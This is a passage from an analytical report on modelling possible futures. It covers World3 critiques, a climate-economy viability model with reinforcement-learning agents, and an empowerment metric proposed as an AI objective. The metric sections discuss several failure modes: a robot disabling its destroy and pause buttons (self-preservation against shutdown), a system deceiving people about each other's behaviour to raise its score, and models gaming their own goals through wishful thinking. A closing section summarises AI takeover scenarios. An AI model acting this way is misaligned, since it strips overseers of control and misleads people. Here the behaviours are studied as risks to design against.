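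The way the equations combine their inputs is another structural choice. In World3, health services, nutrition, pollution and crowding all affect life expectancy. The modelers multiplied these effects, but Hayes points out that they could have added them. With multiplication, life expectancy would fall to zero if health services did, so the modelers set limits of 20 and 80 years. With addition, only the contribution of health services would be lost. Hayes doesn't claim that either method is correct, but varying the constants wouldn't show how much the choice matters.

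Keyfitz writes that "one can find a simulation that leads to any given degree of disaster," and contrasts World3 with a model from the Bariloche group in Argentina. The group found no serious physical limits before 2060 apart from a local shortage of farmland in Asia. Forrester had set resources low and allowed little substitution between them, while the Bariloche group assumed that resources were plentiful. The group also started from the goal of universal development and used the computer to find a path to it.

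In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester (1971) answered his critics by arguing that everyone who makes a decision uses some model, usually a vague mental one, so the only choice is which model to use. A written model at least lets other people find its assumptions, and World3's critics could be so specific because its equations were eventually made public. But a model can be more explicit than its rivals and still be too unreliable to act on. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated how suitable their models were as policy tools.

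### What a match with the past can show

Researchers can now compare World3 with decades of data. Gaya Herrington did so in a master's thesis at Harvard, which she summarized in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021). She compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model with data on population, births, deaths, industry, food, services, resources, pollution, human welfare and ecological footprint. The first scenario was "business as usual". The second, BAU2, doubled the resources and ended in a collapse from pollution. The third assumed unprecedented technological progress and had only a moderate decline. In the fourth, a "stabilized world", people shifted their priorities from industrial growth to health and education.

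The data were close to all four scenarios, but closest to BAU2 and the technology scenario and furthest from the stabilized world. Herrington calls the overall match a testament to the model's accuracy and says she knows of no other model that has forecast so well over several decades. But she notes that several variables hardly differ between scenarios until after 2020, so she couldn't tell whether to expect a sharp fall in welfare, as in BAU2, or a moderate one, as in the technology scenario.

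If two models predicted the data equally well, the data don't change the odds between them. Someone who thought a collapse twice as likely as a moderate decline before seeing Herrington's comparison should still think so afterwards. The data do count against models that predicted something else for the same period, such as an early end to industrial growth.

Even a formula with no mechanism can fit well. Keyfitz took the world population of 4.0 billion in 1975, assumed growth of 1.8% a year and got

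4.0 × 1.018²⁵ ≈ 6.2 billion

for 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Continued to 2100, the same formula gives about 37 billion people, while population in World3's standard run has collapsed by then. Keyfitz didn't believe in the continuation. He expected growth to slow and population to level off at around 8 billion, but that came from his reasoning about births and deaths and not from the fit.

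It also matters which variables match. Heath and colleagues compared the original standard run with data from 1970 onwards. Food and industrial output per person followed the run closely, and population was about 11% above it. The fraction of nonrenewable resources remaining, estimated from fossil fuel data, was well above the model's figure. In the standard run, industry declines because this stock shrinks, so the worst mismatch is in the variable that causes the predicted collapse. A defender of the model can reply that the decline is only late, which the data don't rule out.

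Recalibration has the same limitation, because changing a model's constants cannot add a sector the model lacks. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel et al., 2023) adjusted World3's constants to fit newer data and again found overshoot and collapse, with most peaks higher and a few years later.

Heath and colleagues say that the only way to begin validating the standard run is to observe a collapse, when it would be too late to avoid one. That is too strict for parts of the model, because researchers can test individual links, such as how pollution affects crops or how income affects family size, without waiting for 2100. Hayes notes that climate models also look decades ahead, but much of their credibility comes from well-understood physics, such as how gases absorb radiation, and from decades of careful measurement. The economic and social links in World3 aren't based on laws of comparable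 predictive power.

Past data are even weaker evidence about which futures people could have chosen. The stabilized world scenario matched the data worst in Herrington's comparison, but it assumes a deliberate change of priorities that hadn't happened. The mismatch is evidence about what people did, but it doesn't settle whether they could have reached that world or still can. Herrington thinks a deliberate change of course is still possible, but that time for it is running out fast.

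## A climate and economy model that computes which futures humanity can still reach

World3 calculates one path for each set of assumptions, so its users had to compare separate runs to judge which futures people could still choose. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (Kittel, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2017) addresses that question directly with a much smaller model of carbon, economic output and renewable energy. For each state of the model, it computes whether any sequence of policies could keep the world within chosen limits forever, and whether any could bring it to a state where it would stay within those limits without further policies.

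The framework comes from *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016). It separates a system's default course, which it follows if nobody intervenes, from management, the limited set of ways people can alter that course.

### Three variables and two policies

The state of the model consists of three numbers:

- A is the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level, in billions of tonnes (GtC).
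- Y is the world's yearly economic output, in dollars.
- S is knowledge of how to produce renewable energy. Its unit is the gigajoule (GJ), because it stands for all the renewable energy people have produced so far, less what they have forgotten.

Three equations give the rates of change:

dA/dt = E − A/τ_A

dY/dt = (β − θA) × Y

dS/dt = R − S/τ_S

E is yearly emissions and R is yearly production of renewable energy. Both τ_A and τ_S are 50 years, so each year oceans, plants and soils absorb a fiftieth of the excess carbon, and people forget a fiftieth of their knowledge. The basic growth rate β is 3% a year. The sensitivity θ is 0.0000857, so every 100 GtC of excess carbon lowers economic growth by about 0.86 percentage points.

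The economy needs one gigajoule of energy for every $147 of output (ε). Fossil fuels supply the share

Γ = 1 / (1 + (S/σ)^ρ),

where ρ is 2 and σ is 4 trillion GJ, the level of knowledge at which renewables cost as much as fossil fuels. Renewables supply the rest. Emissions are fossil energy divided by φ, which is 47 billion GJ per GtC. The more renewable energy people produce, the more they learn, and the cheaper it becomes.

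Kittel and colleagues estimate the current state, roughly that of 2015, at 240 GtC of excess carbon, $70 trillion of economic output and 0.5 trillion GJ of renewable knowledge. With these values, fossil fuels supply 98.5% of energy. Emissions are about 10 GtC a year and nature absorbs 4.8 GtC, so excess carbon rises by about 5.2 GtC a year. Climate damage cuts economic growth from 3% to 0.9%, well below the world economy's actual growth rate at the time. Renewable knowledge shrinks slightly, because people forget 10 billion GJ a year and add only 7 billion.

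That last result depends on a cautious estimate. Past consumption of renewable energy was about 2 trillion GJ. The team halved this to allow for forgetting, then halved it again because the data were rough and included hydropower, which has little room to grow. Without the second halving, renewable knowledge would be growing instead of shrinking.

The world is within its limits if A is below 345 GtC and Y is above $40 trillion. The carbon limit corresponds to a concentration of 450 parts per million. The output floor is what the world produced in 2000. Kittel and colleagues say the floor's exact value is open to discussion, and they acknowledge that total output doesn't measure how it is shared among countries and people.

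In the model, a world government has two policies. "Low growth" halves β to 1.5%. "Energy transition" uses taxes or subsidies to halve the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels, which lowers σ to 2.83 trillion GJ. The government can use either policy, both or neither, and can switch at any moment. Switching a policy on and off rapidly has the same effect as applying it at intermediate strength, so these options also cover intermediate policies.

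Without policies, the model has two possible long-run outcomes. In one, people use only fossil fuels, carbon settles at about 350 GtC, and output settles at about $48.4 trillion. In the other, excess carbon falls to zero while output and renewable knowledge grow without end. Kittel and colleagues acknowledge that both outcomes may be unrealistically extreme, but they care mainly about the paths that lead there.

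### Viability kernels and capture basins

Let K be the set of states within both limits. Its viability kernel is

Viab(K) = all states from which some sequence of policies keeps the system in K forever.

A capture basin belongs to a target set Z instead:

Capt(Z) = all states from which some sequence of policies reaches Z in a finite time.

One can also require the system to stay in K on the way to Z. (A stricter, "guaranteed" kernel, of the kind that Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, apply to shared natural resources, must hold against a set of disturbances.)

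A capture basin is a form of reachability, and both definitions give a yes or no for each state rather than a number of bits. Neither has a time horizon, so a target that takes ten thousand years to reach counts as much as one that takes ten.

These two definitions are enough to build the framework's regions. The first region, the shelter, is the viability kernel when people use no policies.

| Region | Can the world stay within limits forever? | Can it reach the shelter? |
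|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Yes, without policies | It is already there |
| Glade | Yes, with policies for a while | Yes, without crossing a limit |
| Lake | Yes, with permanent policies | Only by crossing a limit |
| Backwater | Yes, with permanent policies | No |

The names come from a picture of ducklings on a river. They can rest in the nest, but elsewhere they must swim against the current, and they can't swim back up a waterfall.

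In a lake, people have to choose between staying within the limits and reaching lasting safety. If they stay, they depend on policies forever, and a single lapse could take them outside the limits. If they head for the shelter, they have to live outside the limits for a time. Some lakes are time-limited, so the default current eventually carries the world to where people no longer have both choices. Heitzig and colleagues describe another dilemma, between uninterrupted safety and greater flexibility. It matters for retained choice because the safest region need not be the one with the most options.

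### How the algorithm finds the regions

Kittel and colleagues compute the kernel with the Saint-Pierre algorithm:

1. Cover the states within the limits with a grid of points.
2. For each point and each policy, calculate where the system would be after a short time step, treating its motion as a straight line. Every grid point close enough to that place counts as a possible next state.
3. Delete each point from which no policy leads to a point still on the grid.
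4. Repeat step 3 until there is nothing left to delete.

The surviving points approximate the viability kernel. The calculation for a capture basin instead starts with the target and keeps adding points from which some policy leads into the set built so far.

Output can grow without limit but a grid has to be finite, so the team converts each variable x to x/(m + x), where m is its current value. The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals one half today, which makes the grid finest around the present.

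Both approximations approach the true regions as the grid spacing and time step shrink. Kittel and colleagues report that on any real grid, the kernel comes out slightly too large and the capture basin slightly too small. Finer grids quickly require much more computation. With 100 points along each axis, three variables need a million points, and seven variables would need 100 trillion.

### Where humanity stands

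The calculation places the current state in a time-limited lake. People could use the energy transition policy to build up renewable knowledge and eventually reach the shelter, but carbon would exceed 345 GtC on the way, even if they combined the policy with low growth. They could instead restrict growth and stay within both limits, but they would then keep a fossil-fuel economy that they have to manage forever.

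If the published equations are stepped forward from the current state under the second choice, low growth alone, excess carbon peaks at about 330 GtC after about four decades. By then output has fallen to roughly $45 trillion, and people would have to let growth rise again before output fell below its floor. A steady rate of about 2.7%, between the default and low-growth settings, would keep the economy within the limits from then on.

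This placement depends on where the limits are set. The scientists who proposed the carbon boundary put it at 350 parts per million, with a zone of uncertainty up to 450. Carbon dioxide had already reached 400 in 2015, so under a limit of 350 the world would have been outside the limits, where no state can belong to a lake.

The classification also depends on the grid's resolution. An earlier draft of the paper, *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017), placed humanity in the lake without this caveat. The final version includes it and adds that another method puts the current state in a glade, where there is no dilemma.

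### A learning agent finds another route

The other method is deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues, 2019) used this method to train an agent to manage the same model in up to 10,000 training episodes. Each episode started near the current state and ended early if the agent crossed a limit.

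The agent found paths from the current state to the shelter that stayed within both limits. It had to use both policies at first, since neither was enough alone. Before output reached its floor, it had to drop the low-growth policy and rely mainly on the energy transition. If people had enough renewable knowledge by then, the path turned up towards the shelter. Otherwise it turned down into the backwater, from which they could never reach the shelter.

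The reward affected which future the agent chose. Agents rewarded for distance from the limits always headed for the shelter after enough training. Agents rewarded only for remaining within the limits sometimes settled in the backwater, because it earned them as much reward as the shelter.

If the agent's path obeys the equations and never crosses a limit, the current state is in a glade, even if the grid search failed to find such a path. The algorithm also tends to make capture basins, such as the glade, too small, so it could easily misclassify a state near the glade's edge as part of the lake. It tends to make kernels, such as the shelter, too large, which partly offsets this error. Salge and colleagues' sampling method also underestimated what was reachable.

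As printed, the energy policy in Strnad and colleagues appears much stronger than the one in Kittel and colleagues. Their formula lowers σ to a quarter of its default value, whereas Kittel and colleagues lower it only to about 71%. If the agent really had the stronger policy, the two results would not be comparable.

But the formula is probably a misprint. With σ at a quarter of its default, the energy transition alone would make carbon peak at about 250 GtC within roughly five years, so the agent would not have needed low growth. The weaker version also appears in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which built on this work.

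If so, the disagreement between lake and glade comes only from a change in the search method. The world model's equations, limits and policies stayed the same, so the disagreement isn't a reversal. People who agree completely on a model can still disagree about which futures are reachable under it.

### Moving the carbon-based equilibrium

The model itself is also sensitive to small changes. In the carbon-based equilibrium, output is constant, so climate damage must cancel growth exactly. That means β = θA, or

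A* = β/θ = 0.03/0.0000857 ≈ 350 GtC.

Carbon is constant too, so emissions must equal natural absorption. With no renewables, this gives

Y* = εφA*/τ_A ≈ $48.4 trillion.

Output is above its floor, but carbon is 5 GtC over its limit. Kittel and colleagues therefore count this equilibrium as undesirable. The following table applies the same two formulas to other values of θ.

| Change in θ | Carbon at equilibrium | Output at equilibrium | Within the limits? |
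|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 389 GtC | $53.7 trillion | No, too much carbon |
| None | 350 GtC | $48.4 trillion | No, too much carbon |
| +1.5% | 344.9 GtC | $47.7 trillion | Yes |
| +10% | 318 GtC | $44.0 trillion | Yes |
| +25% | 280 GtC | $38.7 trillion | No, too little output |

Raising θ about 1.5% above its published value brings the equilibrium inside both limits, and it stays there until the increase reaches about 21%. In this model, greater climate damage can make the fossil-fuel economy more acceptable because it stops growth sooner, and a smaller economy emits less.

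Nobody can know θ to within 1.5%. Kittel and colleagues assumed that growth would stop at 2°C of warming, rather than estimating θ from data on climate damage. They took 2°C to correspond to 450 parts per million and converted that to 350 GtC of excess carbon. Their carbon limit also represents 450 parts per million, but they set it at 345 GtC. The difference looks like rounding, but it equals about one year's rise in carbon at the current state. If they had used the same figure for both, the equilibrium would lie exactly on the limit.

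This arithmetic shows only that the equilibrium moves to the other side of the boundary, not that the current state would move to another region or that any policy would change rank. The regions also depend on the path the world takes, which spirals around the equilibrium. Starting from the current state with no policies, excess carbon passes 345 GtC after about 22 years and keeps rising, because output is then still far above its equilibrium level. Raising θ by 1.5% barely affects that path. Finding the new regions would require running the algorithm again.

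### What happens when the policies change

Kittel and colleagues did repeat the calculation with other values, but only for the strength of the two policies.

They first varied the growth rate under the low-growth policy from 1.5% to 3.5%. The backwater exists as long as this rate is below about 2.95%. Above that, even the slower-growing economy's equilibrium is beyond the carbon limit, and the backwater is replaced by "eddies", in which the world can repeatedly return to within the limits but can never stay there. This is the same crossing as before, since 2.95% divided by θ is about 345 GtC.

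On their grid, however, the change appears at about 2.8%. They attribute the difference to numerical inaccuracy. The error is about 5%, more than three times the change in θ that moves the default equilibrium, so the same grid might be too coarse to detect how that change affects the regions.

The backwater also shrinks before it disappears, and is smaller at 2.7% growth than at 1.5% because a weaker policy can't save as many starting states. At 2.7%, the equilibrium has 315 GtC and $43.5 trillion, which is within both limits. Elsewhere, the paper claims that no growth rate puts the equilibrium within both limits, but by its own formula any rate between about 2.5% and 2.95% does.

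They then varied the strength of the energy transition policy. A stronger policy makes the glade considerably larger, because people can reach the shelter from more starting states without crossing a limit. The region that lies outside the limits but from which people can still reach the shelter also grows considerably. Neither change has a sharp threshold like the one at 2.95%.

Kittel and colleagues measure the size of each region by its share of the grid points, which is not the probability of ending up there. The points are evenly spaced only after the conversion that puts today's values at one half, so putting different values at one half would change the shares even if the regions stayed the same.

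Both experiments change what people can do, but keep the climate, the economy and the way people learn the same. Some of those fixed assumptions matter at least as much as θ. One is the exponent ρ, which is the learning exponent of renewables divided by a number for how steeply energy costs rise with production. Data on past prices support a learning exponent of about 0.2, but the cost number is assumed to be 0.1. If it were also 0.2, ρ would be 1 instead of 2, and renewables would supply 11% of energy at the current state instead of 1.5%. Renewable knowledge would then grow rapidly from the start, even without any policy.

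### Later work on the same model

Researchers have kept using the model partly because it is simple. *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that they can plot whole paths through its states because it has so few dimensions, though its dynamics are simpler than real interactions between people and the climate.

Wolf and colleagues trained agents with four learning algorithms and three kinds of reward. The successful agents nearly always began with aggressive policies. Across all three rewards, about 75% of the first 50 actions combined low growth with the energy transition, and the other 25% used the energy transition alone. The agents acted early even when the reward penalized the use of policies, so the benefit of early action outweighed the penalty.

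The agents also reached the green destination easily from some starting states but seemed certain to fail from others. Wolf and colleagues suspect that even a perfect policy would fail from those states, but they leave the exact conditions for failure to further work. An economy that is already large and has little renewable knowledge needs so much fossil energy that it soon crosses the carbon limit.

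They print that limit as 600 GtC, not 345. If the figure refers to excess carbon, as their definition of the variable implies, the carbon-based equilibrium is within both limits even at the published value of θ. They still treat it as undesirable because their agents' goal is the green destination.

The original model has a single decision-maker for the whole world, so it can't represent a country that suffers little climate damage and so has less reason to act. *Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental Simulations* (2024) gives each agent its own climate damage factor between 0 and 1, but lists the same value of θ.

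Strnad and colleagues also tested agents that observe the world imperfectly, using a larger model with seven variables, including population and global temperature. An agent that could observe only population, capital and renewable knowledge still learned to reach the shelter, though more slowly. Random errors in the observations did more harm and could cut the success rate drastically. But these errors affected only what the agent observed, while the model's equations stayed the same. To cope with uncertainty about θ, an agent would need to train under many values of it. Wolf and colleagues leave training across several models to future work.

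In the larger model, agents often went through a phase of using no policies between years 20 and 60. This kept the world within its limits for decades, but carbon crossed its limit after year 100. The agents learned to act earlier only after many more episodes, each starting with a fresh world.

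## A metric of human power for AI systems and its dependence on a model of people

The climate model has a single planner who can follow any course of action the calculation finds. Real people make mistakes, so a future can be reachable in principle even though hardly anyone would get there in practice. Jobst Heitzig, who helped devise the framework of shelters and lakes, has since worked with Ram Potham, an independent researcher, on a measure that accounts for these mistakes. They propose the measure as an objective for AI systems. Such a system would try to keep people able to attain a wide range of things they might want, rather than try to learn what they want.

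*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents the first version of the metric and tests it in a small simulation. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, by the same authors (August 2026), derives a revised version from a list of axioms but has no new experiment. The formulas below are from the revised version, in slightly simpler notation.

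### From a single goal to a choice of action

A goal is a set of world states in which the person has what they want. For each goal g, the AI system works out how well the person would do if they pursued it from the current state s. This is their capability, C. It is 1 if they have already attained the goal, and 0 if everything has ended without it. Otherwise,

C(s, g) = γ_h × E[C(s′, g)],

where E is the average over the possible next states s′. Repeating this step gives the probability that the person attains the goal, reduced by a factor of γ_h for every step they need. If γ_h is 0.99, a goal that someone is certain to attain in ten steps has a capability of about 0.90. A lower γ_h gives more weight to goals that people can attain soon.

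The person's individual power combines their capabilities for all possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ.

Someone who can attain any one of eight goals with certainty and without delay has 3 bits of power, the same as their information-theoretic empowerment. The reliability parameter ζ is greater than 1, so uncertain options count for less. With ζ at 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses with four possible outcomes is worth log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits, because each outcome's probability of ½ is squared.

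The next step combines everyone's individual power:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I(s)), summing over people.

Adding a person lowers P, so P is not a total. If ξ is 1, one person with 1 bit gives a P of 1, while two people with 1 bit each give a P of 0. The formula gives the most weight to whoever has the least power, and more so when ξ is larger. With ξ at 1, if the system takes away a person's last yes-or-no choice, no increase in power for one other person who also had 1 bit can make up for it. With ξ at 2, even unlimited gains for three such people wouldn't make up for it.

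Long-term power covers the future as well:

L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^t × 2^(−η × P(s_t)))^ρ].

The sum runs over the time steps t of one possible future, and E averages over all the futures the world model allows. A lower γ_r gives more weight to the near term. A larger η favors steady power over power that comes and goes, and a larger ρ favors a predictable future over a gamble.

Finally, the system gives every available action a score Q in bits. If an action has only one possible result, its score is the L of the resulting state. If it has several, the score is an average that leans towards the worse ones. The system then picks an action at random, with probabilities proportional to

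2^(β_r × Q).

If β_r is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β_r grows, the system picks the highest-scoring action more reliably. Values in between give what Heitzig and Potham call soft maximization.

### What the world model has to supply

The designer chooses the parameters, but none of them describes how the world works. That information comes from the world model, which has to supply four things:

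| Input | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Transition probabilities | What follows when people and the AI system act |
| Set of possible goals | Which outcomes count as something a person might want |
| Level of detail | Which situations count as different states |
| Model of human behavior | What a person with a given goal would do, including their mistakes |

The set of goals affects the score because some goals come in many more variants than others. Suppose a person can choose either a garden or a boat and be certain of getting it, which gives a score of 1 bit. If the modelers replace "a garden" with fifteen gardens that have different flowers, the same person has sixteen goals and a score of 4 bits.

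An appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests avoiding a separate list of goals by treating every state of the world model as a possible goal. The score then depends on how detailed the model is. In a one-step world with ζ = 2, adding an irrelevant switch that the person controls doubles the number of attainable states and raises their power by 1 bit. Adding a coin toss that nobody controls lowers it by 1 bit, because it halves the chance of reaching any particular state. Describing one option in more detail than another can therefore change which ranks higher. Heitzig and Potham had rejected single-state goals in 2025, partly because such goals wouldn't behave well when someone refined the world model.

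The metric differs most from ordinary empowerment in its model of human behavior. In the version that both papers describe, people act partly out of habit. Otherwise they choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where the value is how likely they think the action is to attain their goal. The rationality β is 0 for someone who chooses at random and infinite for someone who always picks the best action. If a person thinks one of two actions is certain to attain the goal and the other is certain to fail, they pick the wrong one about 5% of the time when β is 3 and about 12% when β is 2.

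The model also includes what people believe about one another, and an AI system can raise its score by making those beliefs false. In an example from the 2025 paper, two people each have a 3/4 chance of reaching their goal if both cooperate. If only one cooperates, that person's chance is 1/3 and the other person succeeds for certain. If neither cooperates, each has a 1/6 chance. Anyone who expects the other to defect therefore does better by cooperating. The system gets its highest score by convincing each of them that the other will defect, because then both cooperate. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the gap between people's beliefs and how others behave.

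In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, the modeled person assumes that the AI system will take the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. They say they chose this assumption "not for realism" but to give the system a reason to make promises. This may well be a good incentive, but it makes the resulting power score harder to interpret as a measurement of what real people can do.

### A menu with 6 or 19 options

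*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* includes an example in which the system decides how many options to offer one person. Each of the k options attains a different goal, and the person makes a single choice. The right option has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0, so the person picks the right one with probability

p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

With no discounting and ζ = 2, all k goals have capability p, so the person's power is log₂(k × p²). For β = 3 and k = 6, p is e³/(e³ + 5), or about 0.80, and power is about 1.94 bits. The figures in the following table are this report's own calculations from the same formula, not results from the paper.

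| Rationality | 6 options | 19 options |
|---|---|---|
| β = 3 | Right choice 80% of the time, 1.94 bits | Right choice 53% of the time, 2.40 bits |
| β = 2 | Right choice 60% of the time, 1.09 bits | Right choice 29% of the time, 0.69 bits |

Going from 6 to 19 options raises the power of the more rational person and lowers that of the less rational one. This difference comes entirely from the model of the person. Ordinary empowerment doesn't account for people's mistakes, so it rises from 2.58 to 4.25 bits for both.

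The two menus tie when β is about 2.46. More generally, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which gives 19 for β = 3 and 6 for β = 2.

A supplement to the 2025 paper suggests that β is between about 3 and 7 if people typically err between 0.1% and 5% of the time. That would exclude the less rational person in the table, but the range still leaves a lot of room for disagreement. The best menu has 19 options at one end of it and about 1,096 at the other. Moving from 19 options to 1,096 raises power from 4.2 to 8.1 bits if β is 7, but lowers it from 2.4 to −1.5 if β is 3. (Power can be negative here because the example includes no goal that the person has already attained.)

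The designer's values also affect the ranking. With ζ at 3, six options score higher (1.62 bits) than 19 (1.48 bits), even for the more rational person. This change comes from the measure, so it doesn't count as a reversal. But someone might reasonably prefer the shorter menu, since even the more rational person gets the wrong thing almost half the time with 19 options. The model also leaves out ways of coping with long menus, such as sorting the options into categories.

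### A robot that decides whether people may pause it

The estimate of how much people need the AI system can matter as much as the estimate of their rationality. In another example, a robot chooses whether to enable a button that pauses it and a button that destroys it. The person has a power of 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, and each working button adds 1. (The formulas treat these figures as effective numbers of goals, not bits.) If the robot expects a real chance that the person would destroy it, it disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to pause it in fewer than about one in eleven time steps.

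Suppose the robot's model puts the person's power without help at 70 instead of 90. By the paper's formula, the threshold drops from about 9% to 2.4%. If the person would press pause 5% of the time, a robot using the estimate of 90 allows it, but one using 70 doesn't. A robot that overestimates its own usefulness is therefore more likely to prevent people from pausing it, and they may need to pause it most when its model is wrong.

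### Chance within one model and doubt between models

The parameter ρ, called "uncertainty aversion", responds only to the uncertainty that the world model contains, so it does not protect people against a mistaken world model. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a future that scores 1 bit or one that scores 5. The average is 3 bits, but the system treats the gamble like a certain score of about 1.9 bits when ρ is 1, and about 1.5 bits when ρ is 2.

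In the earlier example of quick and gradual deployment, model A predicts that people will certainly keep control after quick deployment, so there is no risk for ρ to penalize. An AI system that uses model A and scores futures by the number of attainable end states will rank quick deployment first however large ρ is. Raising ρ makes the system more likely to choose it. When only one future is possible, L equals ρ times that future's score, so doubling ρ doubles the gap between the two options.

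Heitzig and Potham suggest handling uncertain parameters such as β by averaging over a range of values, with a probability for each. If β is equally likely to be 2 or 3, the person's average chance of choosing correctly is 70% with 6 options and 41% with 19. Their power is then 1.55 bits with 6 options and 1.67 bits with 19, so the longer menu gives them slightly more power. This method accounts for the uncertainty only once someone has supplied the probabilities, and under deep uncertainty people can't agree on those. A designer could also combine whole models by adding a variable for which of them is true, but would face the same problem.

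Both papers propose making one such addition by hand. The designer can give the AI system a small chance, at every step, of breaking down or of becoming corrupt and working to reduce human power. The system then has a reason not to make people too dependent on it. This would help with a form of model B in which dependence is harmful because the system might fail, but not if people lost control to a system that kept working as designed.

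### Wishful thinking

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns that faults in training the world model, setting its level of detail or choosing the goals could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate models, and so to "wishful thinking". It describes the model of human behavior as especially vulnerable. The 2025 paper gave a similar warning but mentioned only the training process. Both call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach.

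The menu example shows how an inaccurate model of a person can increase the power a system computes for them. A person with β at 2 who faces 19 options has 0.69 bits of power. Changing the menu can raise this to at most about 1.09 bits. If the system instead assumes that β is 3, it computes 2.40 bits without doing anything for the person. A training process that rewarded high computed power could favor that assumption, unless something else tied the model to people's actual behavior.

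Checking predictions against behavior is harder when the predictions affect the behavior. If a system expects people to fail at a task and takes it over, those people never get the practice that might prove the prediction wrong. The August 2026 paper acknowledges that world models will sometimes have to make predictions that influence their own outcome, and points to work on asking counterfactual questions as a possible remedy.

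The set of goals can be distorted in the same way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, mention a companion manuscript on how a system could game the choice of its own goals. They do not claim that the goal-based measure alone is a safe objective for an AI system.

### How much soft maximization helps

Heitzig and Potham don't want the AI system to maximize its score fully. They argued in 2025 that a less rigid system would explore and could improve its world model, and that it would be less likely to do terrible damage to an important aspect of power that the metric missed. The August 2026 paper adds a third reason, which is that the model itself may contain errors. The designer should set β_r by weighing the risk of actions that are bad according to the metric against the risk of actions that only seem good.

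This helps most when the scores are close. If one action beats another by 0.1 bits and β_r is 5, the system chooses it by odds of only about 1.4 to 1. A tiny predicted advantage therefore won't make the system commit completely to an extreme plan.

However, a wrong model can produce large gaps between scores. Model A puts quick deployment 3 bits ahead, so the odds in its favor are 2^(3 × β_r) to 1. That is 8 to 1 if β_r is 1, and about 33,000 to 1 if β_r is 5. If model B is the true one, even a system with β_r at 1 makes the irreversible mistake eight times out of nine. With β_r at 0.1, the system would almost ignore its scores but still choose quick deployment slightly more than half the time.

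Lowering β_r also weakens the system's correct judgments, because the formula does not distinguish correct scores from wrong ones. If the model rightly rates an action 3 bits below the only alternative, a system with β_r at 1 still takes it one time in nine. Heitzig and Potham discuss a robot that keeps finding new switches, some of which would destroy the world. Because β_r is finite, the robot always has some chance of flipping one of those. Small chances add up over many decisions. For example, a 1% annual risk becomes a 63% risk over a century.

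They suggest that the robot could plan as if it would make many such slips, then act with a higher β_r so that it makes fewer. This might help it avoid situations where a slip would be disastrous, but it can only avoid those its model predicts are dangerous.

With soft maximization, the level of detail in the list of actions also matters. If the modelers list ten slightly different versions of a bad action, the system is about ten times as likely to take one of them. Soft maximization doesn't direct exploration towards what the system most needs to learn either, because an action's probability depends only on its score.

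The August 2026 paper also mentions using the metric as a constraint, so that the system pursues some other aim but may take only actions that wouldn't reduce long-term human power. The system would then have less reason to pursue futures that look good only in its model. But it would still use the same model to judge which actions are permissible, and under model A, quick deployment would be permissible.

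Soft maximization is a reasonable precaution against small errors and pushing a flawed metric to extremes. It gives little protection when the model assigns high probability to a wrong prediction about something irreversible. Neither paper tests it with a wrong model.

### The gridworld experiment

The simulation in the 2025 paper has one robot and one simulated person on a small grid. The person wants to reach a green square but is behind a locked door they can't open. The robot isn't given this goal, so it treats every open cell as a possible goal.

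In the first phase of training, the simulated person learned by trial and error how to reach each cell. In the second, the robot learned which of its own actions increased the person's power, while the person's behavior stayed fixed. Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2, ξ to 1 and η to 1.1, and gradually raised β_r to 5.

They trained the robot five times with different random seeds. Each time it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the person's way. Nobody rewarded it for any of these steps or told it where the person wanted to go. Its score rose most when it gave the person access to parts of the grid that they couldn't reach before.

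This is good evidence that a machine can learn a useful sequence of actions from the metric in a simple setting. It is much weaker evidence about whether the metric works with an inaccurate model, because the robot's model of the person was also the program that moved the person. The robot also trained in the same grid where it had to act, so its experience of how doors and keys work was accurate.

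The task also wouldn't distinguish this metric from alternatives, because opening the door gives the person more reachable cells, so a robot that maximized ordinary empowerment would have a reason to open it too. There was only one person, so the robot never had to trade one person's power against another's. All five runs used the same final β_r, so they can't show whether soft maximization was safer than full maximization.

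A more informative experiment would train the robot with one kind of person and then pair it with another, such as someone who makes more mistakes or who wants the door to stay shut. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people in large, safety-critical environments. Exact calculation is impossible when the world model is very large, so such tests would need other algorithms, which the August 2026 paper leaves to later work.

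## Three accounts of the AI transition judged by the same criterion

The robot in Heitzig and Potham's experiment could practice with doors and keys until it had learned how they work, but nobody can practice the AI transition. Some of the most detailed models of it are written accounts with no transition probabilities. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and surpass people at everything within about a year. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread over decades while people stay in control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence gradually, without any machine seizing power, because economies and states would stop needing them.

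Each account works as a rough world model once a reader identifies its state variables, main causal link and speed. These are enough to argue about which policies would leave people with more choice, but not to compute empowerment in bits, so the verdicts are structured arguments.

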